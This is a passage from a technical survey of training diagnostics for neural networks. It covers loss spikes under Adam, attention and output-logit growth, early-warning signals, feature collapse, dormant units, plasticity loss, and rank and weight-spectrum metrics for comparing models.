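$$v_t = \beta_2 v_{t-1} + (1-\beta_2)\,g_t^2 \qquad\qquad \text{change in weight} = -\eta\,\frac{m_t}{\sqrt{v_t}}$$

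A small $v_t$ means larger steps, which has the same effect as a higher curvature. Bai, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Preconditioners Trigger Loss Spikes in Adam*, argue that many spikes occur because $v_t$ is out of date. Subtracting $v_{t-1}$ from both sides of the first formula gives

$$v_t - v_{t-1} = (1-\beta_2)\,(g_t^2 - v_{t-1})$$

The second moment therefore keeps falling as long as the squared gradient is below it, even if the gradient has started to grow.

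Suppose $\sqrt{v}$ is 0.7 from earlier training and the gradient has dropped to 0.01. With $\beta_2 = 0.999$, a common default, $v$ takes 693 steps to halve. As it falls, the steps slowly grow relative to the gradient, and at some point the weight becomes unstable. If the gradient then grows by 10% per step, it takes about 45 steps to reach 0.7. Meanwhile, $v$ keeps falling, which makes the instability worse, until the gradient exceeds $\sqrt{v}$. Then $v$ rises, the steps shrink, and the loss recovers. With $\beta_2 = 0.95$, $v$ halves in about 14 steps, so it would have followed the gradient down and could follow it back up.

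Bai and colleagues saw this sequence when they used Adam to minimise $\theta^2/2$, which has constant curvature, so a spike does not require training to reach a more sharply curved part of the loss. The effective curvature crossed the limit at step 782, and $v$ kept falling until step 845. When both of Adam's averaging constants were much lower, the loss only oscillated mildly.

The earliest sign of a loss spike should be that Adam's second-moment estimate $v$, for some group of weights, falls by a factor of $\beta_2$ per step. In a transformer with about 10 million parameters and $\beta_2$ set to 0.999, Bai and colleagues measured a factor of 0.999003 in the embeddings and value matrices before each of seven spikes. This is easy to record because Adam already stores $v$. But $v$ falls at that rate whenever gradients are small, and they do not report how often this happens without a spike.

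Bai and colleagues propose a more specific indicator, the curvature in the direction of the gradient. If $\hat H$ is the matrix of second derivatives of the loss, rescaled to account for Adam's step sizes, a loss increase becomes likely when

$$\lambda_{\text{grad}} = \frac{g^\top \hat H g}{\|g\|^2} > \frac{2}{\eta}$$

In a small network, the largest curvature in any direction crossed the limit of $2/\eta$ at step 179. The curvature along the gradient crossed it at step 184, when the spike began. The largest curvature alone gives false alarms. In another small network, it crossed the limit ten times, but only seven spikes followed. Farid also found it 5% to 14% above the limit during ordinary training of a small transformer.

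The curvature along the gradient is more accurate, but it seems to give little or no lead time. It comes from a formula for determining whether the next step will raise the loss. For the 10-million-parameter transformer, Bai and colleagues took the lowest of three consecutive values to filter out noise, and the result matched all seven spikes. One of those values comes from the following step, so this version detects spikes rather than predicting them. The calculation also takes a lot of compute, and Bai and colleagues describe models well above 200 million parameters as a challenge.

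The remedy, lowering $\beta_2$, is more practical than the indicator. It reduced the number of spikes in the small transformer and in a 187-million-parameter language model trained on 100 billion tokens. Many large runs already set $\beta_2$ to 0.95. The K2-Horizon models used the same value and still had hundreds of spikes, so a slowly updating second-moment estimate can't fully explain them.

### Attention logits that grow too large

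An attention logit is the score a head computes from a query and a key before the softmax. If the query and key weights grow during training, the logits grow too, and the softmax becomes sharper. In the "river bank" example, scores of 2, 1 and 0 gave an attention entropy of 0.83. Multiplying these scores by 10 reduces the entropy to about 0.0005, because "river" then receives 99.995% of the attention.

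This causes two problems. First, the head hardly learns any more, because the derivative of an attention weight $p$ with respect to its own score is $p(1-p)$, which falls from 0.22 to 0.00005 in the example. Second, if two tokens have nearly equal scores, a small change in the model's weights can move almost all of the attention from one to the other, so the head's output jumps.

Zhai and colleagues described this failure in 2023 and called it attention entropy collapse. They proved a lower bound on attention entropy that falls exponentially as the logits grow. To prevent the collapse, they divide each weight matrix by its largest singular value and multiply it by a learned number, which keeps the logits from growing quickly.

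The largest attention logit in each head should change first, followed by the attention entropy and then the loss. The logit is also better to watch than the entropy, which falls when an attention sink grows in a healthy model. Before treating a drop in entropy as a warning, one needs to separate the part caused by sink growth from the rest.

Two remedies act on the logits directly. Query-key normalisation rescales every query and key to a fixed length before the dot product. Without learned scales, a head with 128 dimensions then can't produce a logit above $\sqrt{128}$, or about 11.3. Moonshot AI's 2025 report on Kimi K2, a trillion-parameter model, describes the other remedy, a clipping method called QK-Clip. After each training step, if a head's largest logit $S$ exceeded 100, QK-Clip multiplies the head's query and key weights by $\sqrt{100/S}$. If $S$ is 400, this halves both sets of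 weights and so divides every logit by four. Moonshot AI reported no loss spikes over 15.5 trillion tokens.

Here an internal measurement triggers an automatic correction during a very large run. We can't tell from the result how well the logit predicts spikes, because the correction prevents the spikes that the logit would have predicted. We also can't tell how many spikes the run would have had without clipping.

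### Predicting instability from smaller models

Wortsman and colleagues used attention logits in 2023 to predict training instability. They found that small models trained at high learning rates had the same instabilities as large ones. They extrapolated the growth of the largest attention logit with model size and predicted that a model with 4.8 billion parameters would be unstable at a learning rate of 0.01, and the model diverged when they trained it.

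Query-key normalisation has since partly removed the need for this prediction by preventing the logits from growing. Researchers still train small models at high learning rates to study other instabilities. Chen, Somasundaram and colleagues (2026) do this in *The Role of Quantization in Loss Spikes*, with query-key normalisation in every run. The failures they study appear only after long training, so a short test of a small model would miss them.

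Four K2-Horizon models, from 3.7 to 36 billion parameters, trained on the same 22 trillion tokens. Their loss curves were nearly identical once each was divided by its final value. If a larger model's curve departs from that of the smaller ones, the run might therefore be in trouble. However, a live monitor would have to estimate the final loss to make this comparison. The comparison also reveals little about spikes, since the 7B model followed the common curve despite its 403 kept episodes and 43 rollbacks.

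### Output logits and rounding errors

Output logits, the scores that the model's last matrix computes for the tokens in the vocabulary, can also grow during training, and Chen and colleagues explain why.

Each entry of the hidden state is multiplied by one output weight per vocabulary token. The gradients of these weights add up to zero, because the predicted probabilities and the target probabilities both add up to one. Plain gradient descent therefore leaves the average output weight unchanged. Adam divides each gradient by a different number, so the sum is no longer zero. For example, gradients of −0.3, 0.2 and 0.1 add up to zero, but dividing them by 0.3, 0.1 and 0.1 gives −1, 2 and 1, which add up to 2. Over many steps the average output weight drifts, and all the logits can drift with it.

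Adding the same number to every logit does not change the probabilities in exact arithmetic, but it can in bfloat16. Logits of 2.0 and 0.9 make the first token three times as likely as the second. If both drift up by 300, they become 302 and 300.9. Between 256 and 512, bfloat16 can represent only even numbers, so the second logit rounds to 300. The difference is now 2 instead of 1.1, and the first token appears 7.4 times as likely as the second.

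Chen and colleagues call the resulting failures time-bomb spikes. The run looks healthy for most of its length, and then the loss rises and does not come back down. To test the role of rounding, they trained models with 28 million parameters on 16 billion tokens at a learning rate of 0.1, changing only the precision of the output layer. Runs that both stored this layer's weights and calculated in bfloat16 failed first. Runs that stored the weights in 32-bit precision but calculated in bfloat16 failed later, and runs that used 32-bit precision throughout stayed stable. The output logits grew in all three cases, which is good evidence that large logits destabilize training in these models through rounding.

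The rounding error itself is therefore the first quantity to change. To measure it, one recomputes the output logits from a training step's hidden states in 32-bit precision and records their typical difference from the bfloat16 logits. This error grew by orders of magnitude before each failure. The logits alone would have been a poor alarm, because they also grew in the stable runs. Chen and colleagues did not set a threshold or count false alarms, so the lead time of such an alarm is unknown.

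Three remedies that need less compute also kept the error small and prevented the failures. Z-loss adds a penalty to the training loss when the logits drift from zero. Centring subtracts the average output weight after each step. The third remedy trains the output layer with a simpler optimiser that does not rescale gradients individually. Chen and colleagues add that the high learning rates they used may produce spikes unlike those in large runs.

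Chen and colleagues cite another group's finding that bfloat16 rounding errors in the backward pass of attention can also cause instability late in training. The gradients there should again add up to zero, so the same kind of check would work, with the gradients recomputed at higher precision.

### Evidence that anything gives warning

Most of the experiments above looked at what happened before known spikes. A useful alarm must also not go off when no spike is coming, and far fewer studies have tested this.

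The K2-Horizon team used the gradient norm, the length of the vector of all gradients, to model the chance that a spike would begin at each step of the 375B run, controlling for recent spikes and restarts. Almost every training run records this norm. Its values over the last ten steps clearly predicted a spike, while values from 11 to 100 steps earlier added nothing measurable. The odds of a spike rose by a factor of 1.9 in the first phase and 1.8 in the second with each additional standard deviation in the logarithm of the norm over those ten steps.

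A factor of 1.9 is small for such a rare event. The first phase had 267 episodes in at least 210,000 steps, so the chance of a spike at any one step was at most about 0.13%. A norm two standard deviations above normal would raise that chance to less than 0.5%. The team also notes that the rise may be part of the spike itself.

This result doesn't rule out the account of Bai and colleagues. They expect gradients to become unusually small in some layers well before a spike, and a single norm for the whole network could hide that.

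Karlov and Kravatskiy (2026), in *What Can a Time Series of Loss, Weight Norm, or Neuron Activation...*, compared many signals under the same conditions. They trained small transformers to add two numbers modulo 97 (that is, to give the remainder after dividing the sum by 97), a task where the loss can jump sharply long after it has become very small. They chose each rule and its threshold on one set of runs, aiming for at most two false alarms per 10,000 updates, and tested it on new runs with 23 spikes. A warning counted if it came in the 500 updates before a spike.

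| Signal | Spikes caught, out of 23 | False alarms per 10,000 updates |
|---|---|---|
| Loss: roughness | 23 | 2.44 |
| Loss: lowest recent value | 23 | 2.34 |
| Loss: estimated dimension | 22 | 2.44 |
| Weight norm: correlation of successive deviations from trend | 23 | 2.34 |
| Gradient norm: lowest recent value | 22 | 2.34 |
| Output logits: highest log-partition | 20 | 1.91 |
| Attention entropy: lowest recent value | 15 | 1.59 |
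| Attention logits: highest recent value | 4 | 1.70 |

Roughness compares the step-to-step changes in the logarithm of the loss with that logarithm's overall variation during the last 500 updates. A low value, which occurs when the loss follows a smooth trend, triggers the alarm. The estimated dimension is roughly the number of independent quantities needed to reproduce the recent loss history. The log-partition is the logarithm of the sum of $e^z$ over all output logits $z$.

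The simple records did better than the statistics from inside the network. Attention logits did especially poorly, perhaps only because attention did not cause these spikes. The lowest gradient norm did well, which seems to fit the idea that spikes follow a period of very small gradients.

The false alarm rate is higher than it looks. The rates in the study imply about 94,000 scored updates and about 23 false alarms, or about one for every spike. At the same rate, the 375B model's 450,000 steps would produce about 110 false alarms. That may be acceptable for an alarm that saves an extra checkpoint, but not for one that stops the run.

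These rules also probably would not work for language models. Chen and colleagues note that researchers see this kind of spike mainly in small arithmetic tasks, and that one group looked for it while training GPT models and did not find it. The thresholds may not transfer to new settings either. Karlov and Kravatskiy also built a detector for deliberate changes to training, such as freezing part of a network. When they fitted it on one image classifier and applied it to other settings, it caught 26 of 87 changes and raised alarms in 10 of 58 unchanged runs.

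### Spikes that repeat

One stretch of the 375B run suggests that there is something to detect before the loss rises. Near step 199,555, the loss jumped from about 0.9 to 18. The run resumed from the checkpoint at step 199,500 and spiked again. Of six attempts that reached step 199,538, five spiked within the next few steps. Resuming from step 196,000 instead got the run past this point.

The checkpoint at step 199,500 therefore already contained something that made a spike likely about 40 steps later, even though the loss was normal. The data alone can't explain the spike, since the run that started from step 196,000 trained on the same data without one. According to Chen and colleagues, Google's PaLM team also found that spikes did not return when it trained on the same batches from a different checkpoint. In Chen and colleagues' own experiments, skipping the batches that set off fast spikes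 and restoring the optimiser's earlier state only delayed the next spike.

Nobody seems to have compared the activations of such a checkpoint with those of one that was not followed by a loss spike. This would be a fair test of the internal statistics, because the two models would have nearly the same history and almost the same loss. It would also take little compute, since researchers could replay the same batches from both checkpoints.

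### What large runs do about spikes

Large runs rely on prevention and quick recovery more than on prediction. The K2-Horizon runs save a checkpoint about every 250 steps, so an automatic restart loses little work. If the same spike returns, an engineer chooses an earlier checkpoint. The team deliberately set no limit on how many times the monitor can restart a run, because engineers can tell from repeated failures at one step which checkpoint to distrust. Near step 200,520, the 375B run resumed from one checkpoint more than forty times before a rollback of about 500 steps got it past that point.

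Other corrections happen automatically at every step. Gradient clipping scales the gradient down when its norm exceeds 1. In the 375B run, clipping affected 1.5% of steps in the first phase and 0.5% in the second. Z-loss is also common. Chen and colleagues report that removing it from the recipe of Marin, an open training project, made the results substantially worse.

Architectural changes can also limit large values. Four of the K2-Horizon models normalise the hidden state in separate groups of channels, which lowers the maximum value of any entry after normalisation. With 4,096 channels, the limit is 64 for one group and 32 for four. The team credits this with better stability, but the 7B model used four groups and still had more rollbacks than any other model.

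Near the end of K2-V2's training, the team saw that the norm of the weights and the loss had almost stopped changing once the learning rate fell below 1% of its peak. The team suspected that the updates had become too small for the number format, so it kept the learning rate at 1% of its peak for the rest of the run.

Some large runs need little intervention. DeepSeek reported that it trained DeepSeek-V3 on 14.8 trillion tokens without any rollbacks or unrecoverable loss spikes.

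### Whether a finished model shows past spikes

Spikes on discarded branches can't leave a trace in the final weights, because training resumed from a checkpoint saved before they happened. This applies to 69% of the episodes in the first phase of the 375B run and 35% in the second.

The kept spikes did affect the weights, but there is no known way to recognise them afterwards. In the two-weight example, a spike moves the model to a flatter part of the valley. Someone who saw only the final weights could not tell whether a spike had moved the model there or training had started nearby. The trace a spike leaves in Adam's second moments has a half-life of about 14 steps at the setting used for K2-Horizon, and developers rarely publish the second moments with the model.

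Performance is not a reliable sign either. The K2-V2 team found that wide spikes sometimes hurt later performance, which implies that some did not. Bai and colleagues classify the spikes they saw in transformers as neutral, benign, malignant or catastrophic, and say that telling these apart is still an open problem.

Testing whether loss spikes have a lasting effect on a model's activations would require pairs of runs from the same checkpoint, one with a spike and one without, both trained to the end. This would be very expensive for a model with hundreds of billions of parameters, but researchers could start with small models. Until someone runs this experiment, the best evidence of past spikes is the training log, which most developers do not release.

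## Judging the quality of features without labels

Some networks can reach a very low loss with useless features, so judging the features requires examining them directly. This problem is best known from self-supervised learning, in which a network learns from unlabelled data and people later reuse its features for other tasks, such as recognising plants or searching documents.

### Complete and dimensional collapse

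One common method makes two altered copies of each photograph, for example by cropping it in two places and changing its colours. The network computes a code (a vector) for each copy, and training reduces the distance between the two codes. The code is meant to keep what the copies have in common, such as the bird in the picture, and ignore the cropping and colours. But the network can also reduce the distance to zero by giving every photograph the same code, which is called complete collapse.

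Contrastive methods keep the network from giving every photograph the same code by adding a term to the loss that pushes the codes of different photographs apart. The codes may still occupy only a few of the available directions, which is called dimensional collapse. If every code lay on one circle, for instance, any two photographs could have different codes even though the codes occupied only two directions. Jing, Vincent and colleagues found dimensional collapse in a contrastive network whose codes had 128 entries (*Understanding Dimensional Collapse in Contrastive Self-supervised Learning*, 2021). Some of the singular values of the codes' covariance matrix had dropped to zero.

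The spectrum, the list of singular values from largest to smallest, distinguishes these cases. In a healthy network, the values decline gradually. Codes spread evenly around a circle give two equal singular values and 126 zeros, so the effective rank is 2. With complete collapse, all 128 values are zero after centring.

Codes can have a high effective rank after centring even when they have completely collapsed, as with the 100 near-copies in the earlier example. Detecting this collapse also requires recording the fraction of the codes' total squared length that remains after subtracting the average code.

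*A Cookbook of Self-Supervised Learning* (2023) lists several other ways to summarise the spectrum, such as fitting a power law to it or measuring the area under it. They all estimate rank, so they share this limitation.

### Measuring the wrong layer or the wrong inputs

Many self-supervised networks have an encoder, which computes the features people later use, and a small projector, which turns those features into the codes that the loss compares. Measuring the codes may therefore not reveal a problem in the encoder.

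Sun, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *SADL*, found such a problem in models that learn to control simulated objects. Their projector includes batch normalisation, which subtracts the average over the current batch of inputs. This removes anything the inputs have in common, so no loss computed afterwards can correct it. At the start of training, differences between inputs made up about 0.01% of the squared length of the encoder's features. After one pass through the data, they still made up only 3% to 5%, and the effective rank was about 15 in the encoder and 20 in the projector's output. Adding a loss term that acts directly on the encoder raised the share to about 99% and both ranks to about 53. It also cut collapsed runs from five in ten to none.

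*On the Role of the Projector in Contrastive Self-Supervised Learning* (2026) shows that low-rank features at one layer do not imply low-rank features or weights in earlier layers. A layer can shrink or discard directions that were present in its input.

The choice of inputs matters as much as the choice of layer. Dinh and Vo trained one network on images and another on text, both to predict the code of a hidden part from the visible parts. On held-out data, the effective rank settled near 4.7 in both. The image network stayed healthy, but the text network's validation loss jumped at step 9,340. The text network's effective rank later fell to 1.57 on held-out sentences while rising to about 500 on its training sentences, which would have looked like a large improvement to someone who measured only the training data.

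The rank on held-out data showed the collapse once it happened but could not be used to predict it, because the two networks had nearly the same rank for thousands of steps. Dinh and Vo were able to distinguish them early by estimating how much information the visible part gives about the hidden code. This estimate kept rising for images but never reached 0.35 nats for text. They attribute this to the many different words that can fill a gap in a sentence. The prediction with the lowest squared error is the average of all those words' codes, which may not match any of them, and making the codes more alike reduces the error further. After pretraining on 3 million sentences, a text network of this kind scored 50.0% on a two-way classification of film reviews, no better than chance. BERT, which predicts the missing words themselves, scored 81.9%.

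### Dormant units and loss of plasticity

Features can also be good enough for the current task while the network loses its ability to learn the next one. Researchers often suspect dead units as a cause. If a ReLU unit's input is negative for every example, its output is always zero, and so are the gradients of its incoming weights. The unit then stays dead unless changes in earlier layers make its input positive for some example.

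Sokar and colleagues introduced a looser measure in 2023, the dormant unit, which also works for smoother functions that never reach exactly zero. It compares a unit's average activity with that of its layer:

$$s_i = \frac{\bar{h}_i}{\frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n} \bar{h}_k}$$

Here $\bar{h}_i$ is the average absolute activation of unit $i$ over the probe set, and $n$ is the number of units in the layer. A unit is dormant if $s_i$ is at or below a small threshold, such as 0.01. With that threshold, if the average of $\bar{h}_i$ across a layer is 2, any unit with $\bar{h}_i$ of 0.02 or less is dormant.

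The usual starting point for this subject is a 2024 paper in *Nature* by Dohare and colleagues. They trained networks on long series of changing tasks, some built from pictures of handwritten digits, and found that the networks gradually became worse at learning new ones. This is called loss of plasticity, which is different from forgetting old tasks, and it happened sooner in small networks. Later papers cite the work as showing that the weights also grew and the effective rank of the features fell. The remedy Dohare and colleagues proposed, continual backpropagation, regularly gives new starting weights to units with low activity.

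Growing weights can slow learning even when no units are dead. *SingularClip* (2026) explains how this happens in networks whose output doesn't change when the weights are rescaled, a property that normalisation can ensure. In these networks, multiplying the weights by 10 divides their gradients by 10. At a fixed learning rate, the steps therefore shrink as the weights grow, and learning gradually stalls.

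Several later studies found these symptoms together. *Barriers for Learning in an Evolving World* (2025) reports that dead and duplicate units became more common and the effective rank fell as training accuracy dropped, although the symptoms varied among the four architectures tested. *Preserving Plasticity in Continual Learning via Dynamical Isometry* (2026) reports that the methods that performed best in a series of simple video games also tended to keep a higher effective rank and fewer dormant units.

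The symptoms are much less reliable for comparing methods. *Load Balancing Neurons* (2026) reports that effective rank ordered the methods correctly on a long series of ImageNet tasks but not on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes. On CIFAR-100 the curves crossed repeatedly, and six of the seven gaps between neighbouring methods were smaller than their standard errors. ReDo ended with 62.3% of units dormant, compared with 50.0% for ordinary training, even though it works by resetting dormant units.

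In *Continual Reinforcement Learning with Neuroevolution* (2026), ReDo kept the share of dormant units near zero. Without it, PPO, a standard reinforcement learning method, accumulated dormant units in every setting that used ReLU. There were almost none on a simulated running robot, where the networks used the tanh function, which levels off at −1 and 1. Large shifts in the inputs pushed units to these limits, where they hardly learn. At an input of 5, for example, a tanh unit's output is 0.9999 and its derivative is about 0.0002. A count of dormant units misses this failure because the unit's activity is near its maximum.

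### Plasticity in language models

Hernandez-Garcia, Figliolia and Millidge (2026), in *Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?*, tested whether the same symptoms track plasticity in transformers. They trained eight models with 5 to 314 million parameters (not counting embeddings) on eight languages in turn, with 5 billion tokens per language, and repeated the cycle up to 48 times. After each cycle they trained a throwaway copy of the model on 5 billion tokens of Vietnamese, which was not in the cycle, and measured how quickly the copy's loss fell.

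At first, most of the models became better at learning Vietnamese because the other languages helped. Later, every model became worse. The estimated turning point, counted in 5-billion-token blocks, was

$$T = 1.3 \times 10^{-5} \cdot P^{\,0.83}$$

for a model with $P$ parameters. For a billion parameters this gives about 360 blocks, or 1.8 trillion tokens, although that is an extrapolation from much smaller models. The 5, 12 and 27-million-parameter models also lost plasticity when all eight languages were mixed together throughout, so abrupt changes of task are not the only cause.

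None of the internal statistics followed this decline consistently. In the 53-million-parameter model, more than 95% of the units in one layer became dormant. In the 12-million-parameter model, which lost the most plasticity of the three examined closely, the dormant share did not rise after the fifth cycle, although the decline continued. The average weight size rose in the 53-million-parameter model while the model was still getting better at Vietnamese. In the 106-million-parameter model, it fell for twelve cycles after the model had started getting worse.

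Attention entropy was no more consistent. Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues called a head "lazy" if its entropy exceeded 90% of the maximum and "collapsed" if it was below 10%. The share of lazy heads rose before the decline in one model and after it in another. The share of collapsed heads rose in one model and fell in another. A head with a strong attention sink could also be classed as collapsed without being damaged.

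These measurements can still point to a layer worth examining, such as one in which nearly all units are dormant. A safer way to find out whether a model can still learn is to train a copy on something new for a fixed number of steps, as in the experiment with Vietnamese.

### RankMe as a way to choose between models

Garrido and colleagues extended the work on dimensional collapse with a stronger claim, that the spectrum can show which of several trained networks has the best features. Developers of self-supervised methods had mostly chosen training settings by testing on labelled ImageNet photographs, which partly defeats the purpose of learning without labels. Garrido and colleagues computed RankMe from the codes of the unlabelled training images and found that it predicted how well the features would work on other datasets.

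This may be because users often train a simple linear classifier on top of the features, and it can only use directions in which the features vary. If two kinds of bird differ only along a direction that has collapsed, no linear classifier can separate them. But random noise also varies in every direction, so a high rank doesn't show that the variation is useful.

RankMe also measures the projector's output, whereas users want the encoder's features. Garrido and colleagues found that performance on the two rose almost together. But the projector's rank can overstate the encoder's, as it did in the control models with batch normalisation, so this link needs checking for each new design.

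### Rank and performance in 108 language models

Kulkarni, Springer and colleagues (2026) tested a similar claim about language models in *Disentangling Geometry, Performance, and Training in Language Models*. Earlier work on the Pythia models had linked poor performance to a low effective rank of the unembedding matrix, which computes the output logits. Kulkarni, Springer and colleagues calculate effective rank by applying the RankMe formula to this matrix, and they report it as a percentage of the maximum. It is a weight statistic, since it requires no inputs.

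Across 108 language models, the rank correlation between effective rank and loss was −0.70, so models with a higher effective rank usually predicted text better. The models came in six sizes, from 4 to 75 million parameters, and each size was trained with 18 combinations of batch size, weight decay, learning rate and amount of data.

Much of this correlation came from model size. In one set of comparable models, the effective rank was 49% at 4 million parameters, 74% at 28 million and 85% at 75 million, while the loss fell from 6.68 to 4.97 and then 4.62. The number of parameters is enough to predict this order. After Kulkarni and colleagues controlled for the training settings, the correlation shrank to −0.13 in one analysis and −0.26 in another. Adding the effective rank did not improve a prediction based on model size, data and compute.

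Individual models also broke the pattern. Among the 28-million-parameter models, some with a loss near 5 had an effective rank of 40% and others 80%. The reason is that each training setting affects rank and loss in its own way:

| Change in training | Effective rank of the output matrix | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| Larger batches | Rises | Falls, then rises again |
| Stronger weight decay | Rises | Rises in the smallest models, can fall in larger ones |
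| Learning rate ends at 10% of its peak instead of 0–1% | Rises | Rises |
| Higher learning rate | Changes little | Falls in small models, rises in large ones |
| More training data | Rises | Falls |

In a small batch, common tokens dominate the gradient and repeatedly push the rows of the output matrix in similar directions, which lowers its rank. Larger batches average out this effect and raise the rank, but beyond a certain size they no longer improve the model. In the table, only adding more data improved both rank and loss in every size of model, but the runs with more data also used larger batches, which raise the rank by themselves.

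Kulkarni and colleagues also examined whether a low rank makes small models deteriorate late in training. Pythia 14M deteriorates, and its effective rank drops sharply at the same time. They trained a model that differed only in how its attention and feed-forward blocks connect, and it neither deteriorated nor lost rank. A third version, trained on less data and with small batches, gradually lost much of its rank, but its loss did not rise. This is good evidence that a low rank alone does not cause the deterioration, though a sudden drop in rank might still be a useful sign of it.

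The effective rank revealed one fault that the loss did not. Some 4-million-parameter models trained with weak weight decay predicted text well but had a very low effective rank. Their performance fell badly when Kulkarni and colleagues rounded the models' weights to fewer bits, as developers do to make models cheaper to run.

They also measured the effective rank of activations, using the final hidden state of each text's last token. Across the 108 models, higher effective rank went with higher loss, with a correlation of 0.77. Ranking models of different sizes by this statistic, with higher rank taken as better, would therefore have put them largely in reverse order. Controlling only for model size and amount of data reduced the correlation to −0.01. The study did not cover middle layers, and its largest models had only 75 million parameters. Among those largest models, the correlation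 between the output matrix's effective rank and loss was still −0.48 after the controls. Rank may therefore be more informative in bigger models, but this result comes from only 18 models.

### Predicting which image models will fail on new classes

In *Diagnosing Generalization Failures from Representational Geometry Markers*, Chou, Kirsanov and colleagues (2026) asked which of several image classifiers will have the most useful features for classes they have never seen, when all of them do about equally well on the classes they know. Ordinary accuracy is a poor guide to this.

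Chou and colleagues trained networks of several designs on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, using 16 combinations of learning rate and weight decay with three random seeds each. All the networks reached more than 99% accuracy on the training images and 88% to 95% on test images. They then froze each network, trained a linear classifier on its features to distinguish the 100 classes of CIFAR-100, and recorded the classifier's accuracy.

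Their markers describe the cloud of feature vectors that belongs to each class. Suppose one projects the clouds for cats and dogs onto a random space with fewer and fewer dimensions. At some point a flat boundary can separate them only half the time. The number of dimensions at that point is approximately

$$N_{\text{crit}} = \frac{P\, D}{\Psi\,(1 + R^{-2})}$$

where $P$ is the number of classes, $D$ the effective dimension of the clouds, $R$ their radius relative to the distance of their centres from the origin, and $\Psi$ the "utility", which is low if the network has squeezed the clouds in ways that do not help to separate them. With two classes, $D = 10$, $R = 1$ and $\Psi = 0.9$, the result is about 11. Halving $D$ halves it, so flatter clouds make the known classes easier to separate.

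The same flatness predicted worse results on new classes. Chou and colleagues think that such a network has kept only the few features that its original classes required. A conference poster by Chou and colleagues gives these correlations with accuracy on CIFAR-100:

| Architecture | Effective dimension | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 | 0.90 | 0.76 |
| VGG | 0.79 | 0.41 |
| MobileNet | 0.94 | 0.12 |
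| EfficientNetB0 | 0.68 | 0.52 |
| DenseNet121 | 0.95 | 0.45 |

These effects are large and held for two optimisers. The participation ratio, a much simpler measure computed within each class, was also a strong predictor. Both measures need labels for the original training classes but not for the new ones.

Chou and colleagues also tested the markers on published networks. The PyTorch library offers an older and a newer set of weights for each of 20 architectures, and the newer set is more accurate on ImageNet. They predicted that whichever set had clearly higher $D$ and $\Psi$ would do better on nine other datasets, and made no prediction if the difference was unclear. They were right in 92 of 126 comparisons, or 73%. Choosing the set with the higher ImageNet accuracy was right only 37% of the time.

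The second figure overstates how good the markers are. The 126 comparisons cover 14 architectures. ImageNet accuracy always favours the newer weights, while the markers favoured the older weights in 13 of the architectures. Always choosing the older weights, without measuring anything, would have been right in 85 comparisons, or 67%. The markers beat that rule only because they correctly favoured the newer weights for one architecture, WideResNet. On the three vision transformers, they were right in only 12 of 27 comparisons. The experiment shows that ImageNet accuracy is a bad guide to reuse, but the controlled CIFAR experiments are much better evidence for the markers.

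### Diagnosis from the weights alone

Martin and Mahoney proposed a method that needs neither labels nor inputs. Their software, WeightWatcher, takes each layer's weight matrix $W$, computes the eigenvalues of $W^\top W$ and fits a power law to the largest ones. The exponent, $\alpha$, is low if a few eigenvalues are far larger than the rest. According to the theory, a value below 2 suggests that the layer has memorised its training data, and a high value suggests that it is undertrained. The upper end of the healthy range is 4 in *Predicting Privacy Leakage from Weight Spectral Density* (2026) and 6 in other accounts. The *Bielik 11B v2 Technical Report* (2025), which covers a Polish language model, describes applying the method to checkpoints to look for over- and undertrained layers.

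In *Data-Free Metrics Don't Work*, Mason-Williams, Mason-Williams and Dahlqvist (2026) tested whether $\alpha$ follows performance. They trained 100 small networks to recognise handwritten digits, with an average accuracy of 96.8%. Resetting the third, fourth or fifth layer to its initial weights lowered accuracy by less than two percentage points but often raised $\alpha$ far above 6. Giving a layer new random weights reduced accuracy to about 10%, the level expected from guessing, but produced a similar range of $\alpha$. When they gave new random weights to single layers of two ImageNet classifiers and two GPT-2 models, the rank correlation between $\alpha$ and accuracy was between −0.13 and 0.01.

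Other weight statistics can't measure quality because they depend on the size of each weight matrix, which can change without affecting the network's outputs. In a two-layer ReLU network, for example, multiplying the first layer's weights by 10 and dividing the second's by 10 leaves every output the same. The exponent $\alpha$ doesn't have this problem because it depends only on ratios between eigenvalues.

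A network with one layer reset is an artificial case, and even the mildest resets reduced accuracy somewhat. The experiment shows that a layer's $\alpha$ can be wrong in both directions, but not how well $\alpha$ ranks normally trained networks. Mason-Williams and colleagues came closer to testing this by training networks with $\alpha$ fixed at 2–6, 10–12 or 18–20 throughout. All three groups reached similar accuracy.

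*When Does Removing LayerNorm Help?* (2026) provides a counterexample from language models trained in the usual way. Replacing normalisation with Dynamic Tanh raised the share of layers with a healthy $\alpha$ from 63.6% to 92.2%, but validation loss worsened by 27.9%. On this evidence, $\alpha$ should not be the basis for choosing a model, although the method still has defenders, as the title of *Why Heavy-Tailed Weight Spectra Predict Model Quality* (2026) makes clear.

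### When a ranking is worth trusting

The models in a comparison should have the same architecture, training data and training objective, because each of these can change the spectrum on its own. For example, some language models use the same matrix to embed input tokens and to score output tokens. In the 28-million-parameter models of Kulkarni and colleagues, sharing the matrix raised the output matrix's effective rank from 74% to 81%, while the loss got slightly worse. The models must also process the same held-out inputs, and the statistic must come from the layer whose features people will use.

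Meeting these conditions is not enough. The language models that Kulkarni and colleagues compared mostly shared all three, but differences in batch size and weight decay still made the ranking unreliable. Chou and colleagues also varied the learning rate and weight decay, yet their markers worked well. One likely reason is that their networks had similar accuracy on the original task, so the markers had to account only for differences that accuracy did not explain. Without similar accuracy, the markers would fail too, since untrained networks have clouds of very high dimension but poor features.

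Another reason is that they predicted a different kind of result. For language models, the loss on held-out text is easy to measure, and it predicted the loss on unfamiliar text better than the effective rank did. Performance on unseen classes is harder to infer from a test on the original ones. But when Chou and colleagues tested their networks on blurred, noisy or otherwise damaged pictures of the original classes, ordinary test accuracy was the best predictor. A good marker can also lose its advantage if users retrain the whole network instead of only adding a classifier. In that case, older and newer weights reached about the same accuracy, although the older ones sometimes learned faster at first.

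Before relying on a statistic, a team can test it on its own family of models, using one small labelled task of the kind it cares about. With 12 models, the rank correlation between the statistic and task performance must reach about 0.59 to be significant at the 5% level. The statistic should also be better at picking models than simply choosing the one with the lowest validation loss.

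## Monitoring fine-tuning for damage to the representations

Fine-tuning can damage abilities a model already had. One way to look for this damage is to track effective rank or a similar statistic on a probe set. This compares the model only with earlier versions of itself, which avoids many of the problems of ranking different models. But effective rank also changes a lot during successful training.

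### How the spectrum changes during pretraining

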